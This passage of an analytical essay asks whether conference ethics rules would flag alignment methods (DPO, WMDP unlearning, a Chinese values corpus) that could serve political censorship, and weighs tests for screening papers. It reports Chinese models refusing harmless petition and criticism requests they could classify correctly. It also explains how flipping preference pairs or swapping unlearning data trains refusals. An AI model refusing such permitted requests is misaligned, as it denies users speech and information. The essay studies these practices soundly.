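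The training text probably explains some of the slant. Decades of censorship have left gaps in the Chinese-language internet, as Pan and Xu point out, and government positions appear in widely used training data. Such text can affect American models too. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus were friendlier to Beijing when researchers questioned them in Chinese instead of English. OpenAI and Anthropic probably didn't train for this on purpose.

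A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the petition refusals well, since the models could help with the same petition elsewhere. Liu, Yu and colleagues also asked the four Chinese models to classify the requests instead of carrying them out. Three classified them without refusing, and correctly labelled 95.2% of the criticism as involving no mobilisation. They could tell criticism from organising, but still often refused to help with criticism. The researchers suggest that companies may make their models refuse too much to be safe from regulators, that training against other harms may have also made the models refuse political requests, or that the training text may be responsible.

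The timing is weak evidence that regulation led to more refusals. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least in Pan and Xu's study, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. But it also came out of academia, and it is only one model. Neither research team claims to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

Published alignment methods therefore probably contribute to political refusals, but this has not been proven. Regulators demand political restrictions and recommend fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and at least some refusals come from the models themselves. None of these studies traces a political refusal to a particular stage of training, which would probably require the companies' training data and labelling instructions.

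DeepSeek's ethics statement covers users who trick the model into writing plans for explosives and outsiders who fine-tune a public model until its protections fail. In both cases, as in most impact statements, the person causing harm is not the developer.

### Five papers under the 2026 rules

The evidence from China makes it possible to apply the conference rules to a use that regulators have actually asked for. Five papers cover a range of alignment research:

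- In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (NeurIPS 2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that people preferred.
- In the InstructGPT paper (NeurIPS 2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used similar training to make GPT-3 follow instructions of many kinds.
- In *Direct Preference Optimization* (NeurIPS 2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues simplified preference training by removing the separate reward model.
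- In *The WMDP Benchmark* (ICML 2024), Li, Pan and colleagues introduced test questions about dangerous knowledge and a method for removing that knowledge from a model.
- Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *C-VARC*, built a collection of Chinese value rules and used it to train models.

The classifications below are an independent reading of the NeurIPS rules, not conference decisions. They concern the papers' methods, not what the authors disclosed or reviewers flagged. The direct-path test covers negative applications that a paper leads to directly, while the human-rights clause covers any work that "could be used" to deny people rights such as free speech.

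| Paper | Does the direct-path test require authors to mention censorship? | Does the human-rights clause cover the work? |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize* | Probably not | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Arguably | Yes |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | Probably not | Yes |
| *WMDP*, test questions | No | Hardly |
| *WMDP*, removal method | Unclear | Yes, if the right to speech includes access to information |
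| *C-VARC* | Yes | Probably |

### Preference training

The summarisation paper has a narrow application, and someone who wanted to censor a chatbot would have to collect different prompts and comparisons. Censoring summaries would be more direct, since a developer could tell labellers to prefer news summaries that leave out arrests at a protest, and the model would learn to omit them. The developer would still have to choose to do this and supply the labels, so the authors could reasonably claim that their work did not lead directly to the harm.

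The InstructGPT method is closer to the harm because it trains a general assistant. Such an assistant has to handle sensitive requests somehow, and the developer can influence how by changing the labelling instructions. The method's usefulness for many other purposes is not enough by itself to exempt it. The checklist gives the example that authors may legitimately point out that "an improvement in the quality of generative models" could help people make deepfakes, and better generative models also have many harmless uses.

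*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, has the best claim to the exemption for "a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks". It replaces the reward model and the reinforcement learning of standard preference training with a single step. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *y₁* and a rejected answer *y₂*, it minimises

−log σ( β log[ π(*y₁*|*x*) / π₀(*y₁*|*x*) ] − β log[ π(*y₂*|*x*) / π₀(*y₂*|*x*) ] )

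As before, σ is the logistic function, π is the model being trained, π₀ is its starting point, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from π₀. Each fraction compares the model's current probability of writing an answer with its probability at the start. The quantity shrinks when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

A developer who swaps *y₁* and *y₂* in every pair can train the opposite preference with the same program and the same answers. Data that trained a model to answer questions about a massacre would then train it to refuse them.

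*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) shows the same flexibility on a larger scale. The researchers used DPO to train separate versions of models towards each of 49 values, with 4,000 pairs of answers per value. They dropped other values on their list because public datasets contained too few suitable pairs, but a government or a large company could pay people to produce more.

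The two NeurIPS rules differ most on a paper like DPO. Under one, an author who treats DPO as a generic optimisation algorithm does not have to mention censorship. Under the other, the code of ethics, NeurIPS strongly discourages the same paper because somebody could use the method to suppress speech. NeurIPS presumably did not intend to discourage a method that developers also use to make models refuse dangerous requests, but the clause includes no way to weigh possible misuse against the benefits.

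The clause could even discourage work that helps people speak freely. *Refusal Steering* used control over a model's behaviour to undo political refusals, but someone could presumably use the same kind of control to strengthen them. Read literally, the clause covers the method regardless of how the paper used it.

A stricter reading would limit the clause to the speech of people, not of models, since a chatbot that refuses a question does not stop the user from talking. This would weaken the clause, but probably not enough to exempt general steerability methods. A person who asks for help with a petition is trying to speak, and a model that helps with petitions everywhere except in that person's country makes it harder to do so. International human rights law also treats seeking and receiving information as part of free expression. The code does not define the right to speech, so a reviewer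 could defend either reading.

A paper's date may also matter. ICML exempts authors from fully covering risks that arise when people apply general-purpose methods in "unforeseeable or speculative ways". In 2020, political censorship by chatbot was largely speculative. Since November 2025, a Chinese national standard has named fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to correct a model's output and listed political content among the risks. A new paper on preference training could hardly treat this use as unforeseeable, but the NeurIPS exemption could still apply because it covers even foreseeable harms.

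### Removing dangerous knowledge

The *WMDP* paper seems the easiest to approve. Its multiple-choice questions measure whether a model has knowledge that could help someone develop biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. They would be of little use to a censor. The more relevant NeurIPS rule is the safeguards item, because a careless set of questions could reveal dangerous information.

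The removal method is harder to classify. It uses two collections of text, one about the dangerous subject and one about ordinary subjects. In simplified form, it adjusts the model to minimise

average ‖*h*(*d*) − *c*·*u*‖² + α · average ‖*h*(*b*) − *h₀*(*b*)‖²

where *d* is dangerous text, *b* is ordinary text, and *h* and *h₀* are the internal activity of the adjusted and original models at a chosen layer. The first term pushes the model's activity on dangerous text towards *u*, a random direction scaled by *c*, so that the later layers receive something close to noise. The second keeps its activity on ordinary text close to the original, and α sets how much this matters.

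The formula does not refer to weapons, so a developer could replace the virology papers with accounts of a massacre, keep everything else, and try to make the model forget the event. This change seems no harder than replacing the labels in preference training, so the removal method has about as direct a path to censorship as InstructGPT does. Censorship is further from the removal method's intended purpose, and a reviewer could reasonably count that in the authors' favour, but the direct-path test does not mention purpose.

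A censor would probably find removal less useful than preference training. Knowledge of how to modify a virus sits mostly in specialised papers, but a famous political event turns up in biographies, travel guides and novels, so it would be difficult to remove without damaging related knowledge. Deleting the facts also would not give regulators an approved account of history, if they want one. Under the Chinese standard, models should also answer some questions about the country's history, and a model with a gap in its knowledge may invent something. Pan and Xu note that false answers can come from sparse knowledge as well as from deliberate filtering, so the answer about the Japanese scientist could have arisen either way.

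The standard mentions machine unlearning, the general name for such removal methods, only as a way to deal with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. This is weak evidence about what companies do, since they could use unlearning for other purposes, but it suggests that political deletion is a more speculative use than political fine-tuning. Under the ICML exemption, leaving censorship out of a removal paper would therefore be easier to justify than leaving it out of a paper on a new preference-training method.

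The human-rights clause applies regardless of how practical a harmful use is. If "speech" includes access to information, deleting political facts can deny people speech, and the clause covers the removal method as well as DPO. A conference that applied the clause strictly would then discourage some of the research most clearly aimed at preventing mass deaths.

### Training a model on a state's values

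Most of these papers present a method that works for many values, but Wu and colleagues start from a particular set. Their corpus contains 257,609 short rules of behaviour, arranged under the 12 core socialist values and 50 more specific ones. They took candidate rules from two existing English-language collections and extracted others from Chinese sources, including the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper.

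Annotators reviewed 36,000 of the rules, checking among other things whether each one conflicted with the value framework, and found 204 that did. These and other faulty rules were rewritten where possible, and a language model helped review the rest of the corpus.

The researchers gave DeepSeek's V4-Pro a rule and had it write a question a user might ask about a relevant situation. In a separate step, the same model answered the question without seeing the rule. They then fine-tuned two smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, on 5,000 of these questions and answers. On a test of moral judgment in Chinese, Qwen's score rose from 81.5% to 86.1% and Llama's from 62.9% to 66.0%. Questions written from only the names of abstract values worked less well, and made Llama worse than it was before fine-tuning.

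Many of the rules in this dataset concern everyday personal behaviour, and Chinese users may well want models that understand local customs, so it would be unfair to call it a censorship dataset. The moral judgment test does not measure whether the models refuse political questions or give slanted answers, so the results are not evidence that training made them censor anything.

Politics does appear elsewhere in the paper. The researchers compared the corpus with the English-language collections on six sensitive themes where their rules differed. They asked models and people to choose among a response based on the Chinese rules, one based on the English-language rules, and a distractor. On politics, DeepSeek and the two other Chinese models chose the response based on the Chinese rules 80–86% of the time, and the five Chinese annotators averaged 86%. Claude and Gemini chose it less than 30%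 of the time. Wu and colleagues based their conclusions about cultural consistency only on the other five themes.

The paper's ethics section is unusually clear about whose values the corpus represents. It explains that the framework is limited in scope and does not define universal values, and that the preferences in the experiments are not moral truths. It also reports that annotators gave informed consent and earned 1.5 times the local minimum hourly wage. It does not discuss misuse, or the possibility that a company could use the corpus to meet political requirements.

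Under the direct-path test, the authors should probably have mentioned that possibility. The Interim Measures require companies to uphold the same core socialist values, and the researchers had already turned those values into training data and fine-tuned two models. A company would mainly have to repeat the process on its own model, perhaps with more of the political rules. The case for disclosure would be even stronger at the ACL conferences, which encourage authors to discuss indirect paths as well as direct ones.

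The human-rights clause is harder to apply than it looks. A rule against criticising officials might deny people free speech, but a rule about honesty between friends does not, even if it comes from a state's list of values. A reviewer would have to read the political rules themselves, because the size of the corpus and the name of the framework don't show whether the clause applies.

The NeurIPS checklist allows for authors who have to explain a conflict between the code of ethics and the law. It tells them to preserve their anonymity if they mention special considerations "due to laws or regulations in their jurisdiction". Chinese law did not oblige these researchers to train a model on socialist values, because the Interim Measures exempt research that is not offered to the public, so they could not have used the Measures to excuse a departure from the code.

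*C-VARC* is easier for conferences to flag than DPO because it names the values, and a keyword search for "socialist" would find it at once. But DPO would help the same company train those values, as well as any others it chose, and it presents only an algorithm, so a reviewer would have no values to question. A researcher who wanted to avoid an ethics flag could publish the training method and leave the choice of values to whoever uses it.

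## Whether any test could sort alignment papers by who they empower

A conference that stopped *C-VARC* and accepted *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) would be holding back the paper that helps a censor less. To sort alignment papers by who gains power from them, reviewers would need a test based on what a method lets people do, and which people. They have at least five options:

| Test | What a reviewer must know | Does an anonymous submission show it? |
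|---|---|---|
| Stated application | What the authors present the method as being for | Yes |
| Specificity to a catastrophic hazard | Whether the method works just as well on other subjects | Only if the authors tried it on them |
| Added capability | How much easier the method makes censorship than existing methods do | Partly, through comparisons with published methods |
| Likely adopters | Who will use the method over the following years | No |
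| Institution or funder | Who employs the authors and who paid for the work | No, though the organisers know the authors' employers |

### Who gains from publication

Publishing research can help people misuse it, but it can also help others protect against that misuse. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2019) explain what determines which effect is larger. How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can absorb and apply it. How much it helps defenders depends on how many more people will look for a protection once the research is public, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to put into use.

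Publication makes the most difference to attackers who can use a result but could not have found it themselves, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". An attacker with few skills can't do much with a paper, and one with a strong research team may not need it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers adopted computer security's preference for disclosure, and that it may not suit AI. Disclosure helps in security because manufacturers can patch software flaws, but no patch can stop people from believing a convincing fake.

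Censorship by a model's own developer is an awkward case because the attacker runs the system and the defenders are its users. Techniques such as the one in *Refusal Steering* offer some protection, but they need access to the model's internal activity, which people using a chatbot on a company's website don't have. A Chinese provider that offered the public an uncensored version would probably break the Interim Measures, so the protection is unlikely to reach the people who most need it.

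The roles are reversed when requests are about nerve agents. The developer is then the defender, some of the users are attackers, and a better training method helps the defence. A single paper on preference training can therefore help attackers censor and help defenders prevent mass killing, so a reviewer would have to decide how much censorship to accept for how much protection. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors help a reviewer estimate each effect, but not weigh one against the other.

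### Stated application

The easiest test is to read a method's stated purpose, which a reviewer can do using only the submission. NeurIPS already applies a version of this test when it refuses research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal.

Authors can also change that evidence easily. A team with a method that stops a model from discussing strikes could demonstrate it on recipes for explosives without changing the algorithm, and the paper would then look like catastrophe-specific safety research. Authors could also leave out applications entirely. In 2026, NeurIPS asks them to choose a contribution type, such as "Use-Inspired" for methods tied to a real-world use case, and expects most papers to fall under "General".

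Computer vision researchers have long used neutral wording, though not necessarily to get past reviewers. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a study of computer vision papers found that they often described people as "objects". A reviewer checking such a paper for surveillance would find object tracking and no mention of people.

Even with an honest description of a paper's purpose, a reviewer may not be able to tell who the work will empower. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) discusses humanitarian projects to find landmines, including some that military organisations fund. These projects can meet a community's needs, but an army could also reuse the technology in its operations.

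### Specificity to a catastrophic hazard

A reviewer could instead ask whether a method is limited to the dangerous subject it was built for. The *WMDP* test questions would pass, because they measure very little besides knowledge related to weapons and attacks.

It takes an experiment to tell whether the removal method from the same paper is general, such as running it on texts about cricket. If this removes only the model's knowledge of cricket, the method is general, whatever its intended use.

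A conference that used this test would give authors a reason not to run the experiment. A team that tried its method on ten subjects would look worse than a team that tried it only on pathogens. Reviewers could ask for the missing experiment, but the review period is short, and a team that expected an unwelcome result could choose a subject on which the method works badly.

Still, a team that hid its method's generality would weaken its case for acceptance, because technical reviewers tend to like methods that work on many problems. Rewording the stated application would weaken that case much less.

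The larger difficulty is deciding what to do with the papers that fail, because almost every general steerability method would fail, including those that developers use mainly to make models refuse dangerous requests. The test could identify a few papers that are of little use to a censor, but it could not rank the rest.

### Added capability over published methods

Since most alignment methods are general, reviewers might focus on how much a new one adds. If a censor can get nearly the same result from a paper published in 2023, the new paper changes little. This is the first of Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, whether attackers would have had the knowledge anyway.

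An anonymous submission contains some of the evidence of who would gain power from a paper. Authors usually compare a new method with earlier ones, and technical reviewers check the comparison. But these comparisons measure accuracy or the number of labels a method needs, so a reviewer would have to work out how the results affect anyone's power.

Suppose training a model to refuse a set of political requests takes 50,000 labelled comparisons at $2 each, and a new method halves that number, saving $50,000. A large company would have gone ahead anyway, but a small firm working for a poor government might be able to afford the project for the first time. The reviewer would need to know which kind of developer is waiting for the method. Companies also keep some methods secret, so a result that looks new to a reviewer may already be routine inside one of them.

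Any threshold would let small advances through, and these add up. Suppose reviewers stopped only papers that cut the cost of censorship by 25% or more. Ten successive papers that each cut it by 20% would all get in, and together they would cut it by 89%:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

Authors with a larger advance could split it between two papers. Or they could claim a big improvement in the introduction and write in the checklist that their work raises no problems beyond those of earlier methods, a defence authors were already using in 2020.

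The test would also place the greatest burden on the papers that conferences most want, because technical reviewers reward large improvements. It measures only the size of an improvement, so it can't show whether censors or safety teams gain more from it.

### Likely adopters

Predicting who will use a method comes closest to the question of who gains power from it. It is also the hardest of the five tests to apply, because it depends on the future choices of people the authors mostly don't know.

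Researchers have at least been able to trace past work to some of its users. *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) does this for computer vision. According to Scimex, the researchers took papers from one long-running conference between 1990 and 2020 and followed them to the patents that cited them. They analysed more than 19,000 papers and more than 23,000 patents, and examined a random sample of 100 papers and patents closely.

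In that sample, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about people, according to Nature Asia. Kalluri and colleagues also found that the number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s. The field became much larger over that period, which may explain part of the rise. The United States and China produced the most of this work.

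The study is good evidence that computer vision as a field has fed surveillance. It would be much harder to turn its method into a test for single papers:

- It works backwards. A patent can cite a paper only after the paper is public, often years later, and a reviewer has to decide before then.
- A citation in a patent shows that the applicant or an examiner considered the paper relevant. It doesn't show that anyone built the invention, or that it needed the paper.
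- Extracting data about people covers a tumour scan as well as a police camera. If 90% of papers meet a criterion, reviewers can't use it to pick out the worrying ones.
- A company that fine-tunes a chatbot to refuse political questions has no need to patent what it did, so a search of patents could miss it completely.

Alignment researchers could try something similar with companies' technical reports, which contain other citations like DeepSeek's of the InstructGPT paper. Such a study might show which types of method companies under censorship laws adopt, and how soon. Reviewers could then judge a new paper by who has adopted similar methods. But the study would probably show that nearly everyone uses preference training, including both censors and safety teams.

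Garcia and Katirai write that tracing a technology all the way to a finished product is often impossible without leaked documents, because companies and armies publish too little. Authors could take advantage of this. If a team wrote that it expects hospitals to use its method, a reviewer would have no way to show that a ministry of information would use it more.

### The authors' institution or funder

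Conference organisers can look up an author's employer, though not a method's future users. Reviewers can't do this because submissions are anonymous, and NeurIPS tells authors to leave out the acknowledgements, where researchers usually thank their funders. But the organisers collect every author's name, and authors' profiles must include even part-time consulting. NeurIPS uses the last three years of this history to keep reviewers away from colleagues' papers, and it could run a second check on the same data without telling the reviewers anything. The history doesn't include grants, so the organisers would have to ask about funders separately.

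Deciding which institutions are worrying would take far more work. Garcia and Katirai tried this with the sponsors of the three main computer vision conferences. They collected 1,402 sponsorships from 36 meetings between 2004 and 2024, then merged duplicates and removed universities, publishers and other organisations outside their scope, which left 469 companies and research institutes. They checked each one's official website, searched the web and consulted databases of arms makers and surveillance companies. Assembling the data took ten months.

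Forty-four percent of the sponsors had documented military or surveillance ties. About 30% of these sponsors (roughly 60 organisations) did not disclose the ties publicly. A conference that relied on what institutions say about themselves would have missed those ties.

A label for a whole company is also a poor guide to a single paper. A conglomerate with a defence division gets the same label whether its employees submit work on drones or on crop diseases. The researchers also had to define surveillance, and they chose a definition that involves actual or potential harm, coercion or domination, rather than a neutral one that covers any attention to people. Reviewers who disagreed about the definition could disagree about how to label the same company.

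Researchers and companies could evade an institutional test in several ways. A researcher with two jobs could list only the university on the paper, though NeurIPS requires both employers in the author's profile. A company could fund a project through a foundation, or leave its employee off the author list. These steps are dishonest to varying degrees, and organisers would have trouble detecting any of them.

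Even perfect information about a paper's authors would not show who will use it. OpenAI wrote the InstructGPT paper, and DeepSeek cites it. A test that screened out papers from Chinese companies would have accepted this one without stopping those companies from using it.

### The NeurIPS sanctions rule

In March 2026, NeurIPS tried a broad institutional rule for legal rather than ethical reasons. Under its handbook, released on 23 March, the foundation that runs the conference could not provide services, including peer review and publishing, to organisations under US sanctions. The handbook included a link to a government search tool.

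The tool covered far more than the list the conference must follow. According to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*, it included the Entity List, which restricts trade with the organisations on it, and a list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The United States limits business with these organisations but has no rules about their academic publishing or conference attendance. The policy would have affected researchers at Tencent and Huawei, who regularly present at NeurIPS. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) also names the facial recognition companies Megvii and CloudWalk, and reports that the policy appeared to exclude co-authors from other institutions too.

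Chinese organisations reacted within days. On 25 March, the China Computer Federation asked researchers to stop reviewing for NeurIPS and submitting papers to it, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated body, accused the conference of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", as quoted in Tang's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (2026). In its *Statement* (2026), dated 27 March, CAST stopped funding travel to the conference and withdrew recognition from papers accepted there in 2026.

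Some researchers outside China also objected. WIRED reported that at least six people publicly turned down invitations to be area chairs, including Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who had served every year since 2020. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* quotes Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, who called the policy as first worded "pointless and self-destructive".

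NeurIPS backed down on 27 March. In its statement, NeurIPS explained that it had linked to a tool covering a much broader set of restrictions than it had to follow, blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers, and apologised. Baptista reported for Reuters that the ban again covered only the list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the US Treasury often uses against militants and drug traffickers. (Tang described the original rule as limited to that list, with about 873 Chinese entities on it, but the conference's own explanation supports the broader reading.)

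The corrected rule still requires some judgement. NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility* bars people and institutions on the list, and anyone the conference "reasonably believes" to represent or be affiliated with them. It also wrongly places the office that keeps the list in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

The Wire China reported in April that CAST had kept its penalty despite the apology. A former NeurIPS area chair told the magazine that many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look politically incorrect in China and damage their careers.

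This rule was about the simplest institutional test a conference could run, since it only had to match names against a government list. The organisers still made it far too broad. For an ethical version, they would have to write their own list and defend every entry without being able to say the law required it. The rule also ignored what the papers contained. As first worded, it would have excluded a Huawei paper on medical scans and admitted an American paper on cheaper preference training, which Huawei's engineers could then have read.

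### How many papers a test would catch

Suppose a conference receives 1,000 alignment papers, of which 100 are of concern because they would mainly strengthen censors. Reviewers flag 13% of those 100 and 2% of the other 900. They flag 13 papers correctly and 18 mistakenly, and miss the other 87 of concern.

The 13% is borrowed and is not a measured detection rate. It is the share of one committee's flagged papers that the other also flagged in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where the flags covered ethical problems of every kind. The 2% is close to how often a committee flagged a paper that the other had passed. Two committees can overlook the same problem or make the same mistake, so the rate at which reviewers would detect worrying alignment papers could be well above or below 13%. The results change a good deal with it:

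| Share of worrying papers flagged | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Flags that are correct | Worrying papers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 18 | 22% | 95 |
| 13% | 13 | 18 | 42% | 87 |
| 25% | 25 | 18 | 58% | 75 |
| 50% | 50 | 18 | 74% | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 18 | 83% | 10 |

The number of worrying papers is also invented. If only ten of the 1,000 were worrying, reviewers with the same error rates would flag about one of them correctly and about 20 other papers by mistake.

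Each added committee would help only a little. If five committees worked independently, each with the original error rates, and a flag from any of them counted, they would catch about half of the worrying papers and also flag about 86 of the harmless ones. Real committees would catch fewer of the worrying papers if they tended to overlook the same ones, as they might with general methods.

A censor needs only one method that works, so catching half the papers would not halve what a censor can do. Suppose three of the worrying papers describe methods that would serve equally well. If reviewers flag each paper independently with probability *p*, they flag all three with probability *p*³. That is about 0.2% when *p* is 13%, and 12.5% when *p* is 50%. Even when *p* is 90%, at least one paper would get through about a quarter of the time.

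The arithmetic assumes that every worrying paper is equally easy to spot, which overstates how well the reviewers would do. They would spot *C-VARC* more easily than DPO, so the 13 papers they caught might help censors less than the average paper they missed. Some of the 18 mistaken flags would probably be on studies of political refusals, which have to discuss censorship.

### The argument for publishing selectively

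Selective publication means releasing most research openly but delaying or withholding the parts that would help attackers most. Its supporters can point out that authors can reverse a decision to withhold a method, but not a decision to publish it. A year's delay might be worthwhile if a government is about to build its first censored chatbot.

The groups most affected would be those that could follow clear instructions, especially with working code, but could not develop the method themselves, such as a small state with a few competent engineers and no research laboratory. A conference might let authors publish their results and give the full instructions only to researchers who apply for them, although it would first have to relax its requirement that papers be reproducible.

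There is also a case for making this a common rule instead of leaving it to each author's conscience. Sahoo and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint puts careful institutions at a disadvantage, because they give up money and influence to less careful competitors. Their argument is about military funding, but a researcher who withholds a method while a rival publishes a similar one is in much the same position. A conference-wide rule would at least treat the conference's own authors alike, though their rivals could still publish elsewhere.

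Withholding works best when authors can separate the dangerous part of their work from the rest. The creators of a test about weapons could keep the most revealing questions private and still publish the scores. *C-VARC* could have released the rules about everyday manners without the political ones. The DPO paper has no such part to leave out, because its contribution is the formula.

### Could capable states reinvent the methods?

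The most common objection is that a capable state doesn't need anyone else's papers. This is convincing for China, which overtook the United States in papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025, according to an analysis cited by The Wire China. Tsinghua University was listed on 390 of them, more than any other institution, and WIRED notes that Alibaba researchers won one of the best-paper awards for work related to Qwen. Methods also spread from China to other countries. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and Qwen had changed practices across the industry.

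A country with that much talent would probably find a useful alignment method soon after anyone else did, if not before. An American conference that withheld such a method would gain a short delay at most, and might push Chinese researchers towards conferences it has no influence over. The Wire China reported that after the sanctions episode, CAST and other national bodies asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how those conferences could become more competitive.

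The objection is less convincing for governments with few researchers of their own. But they can instead adapt a downloadable Chinese model that already refuses many political requests. Withholding a paper would slow them down only if the developers of such models also withheld their models, which no conference can arrange.

### Does openness help outsiders detect censorship?

Openness can also help people who watch for censorship. Shevlane and Dafoe count transparency among the benefits of publishing, since it lets outsiders see what developers can do. If alignment methods were secret, the public would know less about how a company could shape a chatbot's answers, and regulators would find it harder to ask good questions.

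There is less evidence for this than one might expect. Pan and Xu, and later Liu, Yu and colleagues, needed access to the models and a well-designed set of prompts to measure political refusals. A published training method would have made little difference to either study.

To find out where a refusal comes from, *Refusal Steering* used both a published technique and the model weights Alibaba had released. Nobody seems to have measured how much open papers and open models each contribute to detecting censorship, but in these examples the models matter more. A conference could therefore withhold some training methods without preventing people from monitoring censorship, provided they still had access to the models.

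Shevlane and Dafoe point out that detection has limits as a defence. A study proving that a chatbot withholds information about a massacre helps journalists and foreign regulators, but the person who asked the chatbot still doesn't get an answer and may never hear of the study.

### Who would make the political judgements?

Reviewers must decide which restrictions count as censorship before they can decide that a paper mainly helps censors. The Chinese rules cover terrorism and discrimination as well as subversion. Germany bans Holocaust denial, so a company there might train a chatbot not to produce it. Many reviewers would accept that restriction and reject one on criticising a president, but they would be relying on their views about government. Their training as machine learning researchers does not qualify them to settle harder cases, such as a ban on insulting a religion.

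Reviewers would also have trouble agreeing. Roughly half of the papers presented at NeurIPS in 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background, according to an analysis by *The Economist* cited by WIRED. Some of these researchers may dislike their government's rules and still object to an American conference deciding which countries should have a method. Others may have relatives, grants or jobs that would be at risk if they criticised those rules, even in an anonymous review.

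A supporter of selective publication can fairly answer that conferences already make political judgements, as the NeurIPS organisers did in their weapons rule and human-rights clause. Publishing everything also has political effects, since it most helps those with the computers and labellers to use the research. But these judgements are easier to defend when reviewers can apply them to what is in the paper, as they usually can when the paper describes a weapon.

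Sahoo and colleagues would have researchers share the decision with others. They propose bodies for surveillance technology in which civil rights advocates and people under surveillance would have as much power as technical experts, including the power to block a project. For political censorship, the equivalent members might be journalists and dissidents. These members would know far more than most reviewers about how censors work and what censors lack, but they might be no better at judging whether a new training formula would supply it. Choosing the members would also be a political decision. A journalist in exile may not represent people who stayed, and a government could put forward its own experts. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that hostile actors could capture such a body. A censoring state might then gain a say over which methods everyone else can use.
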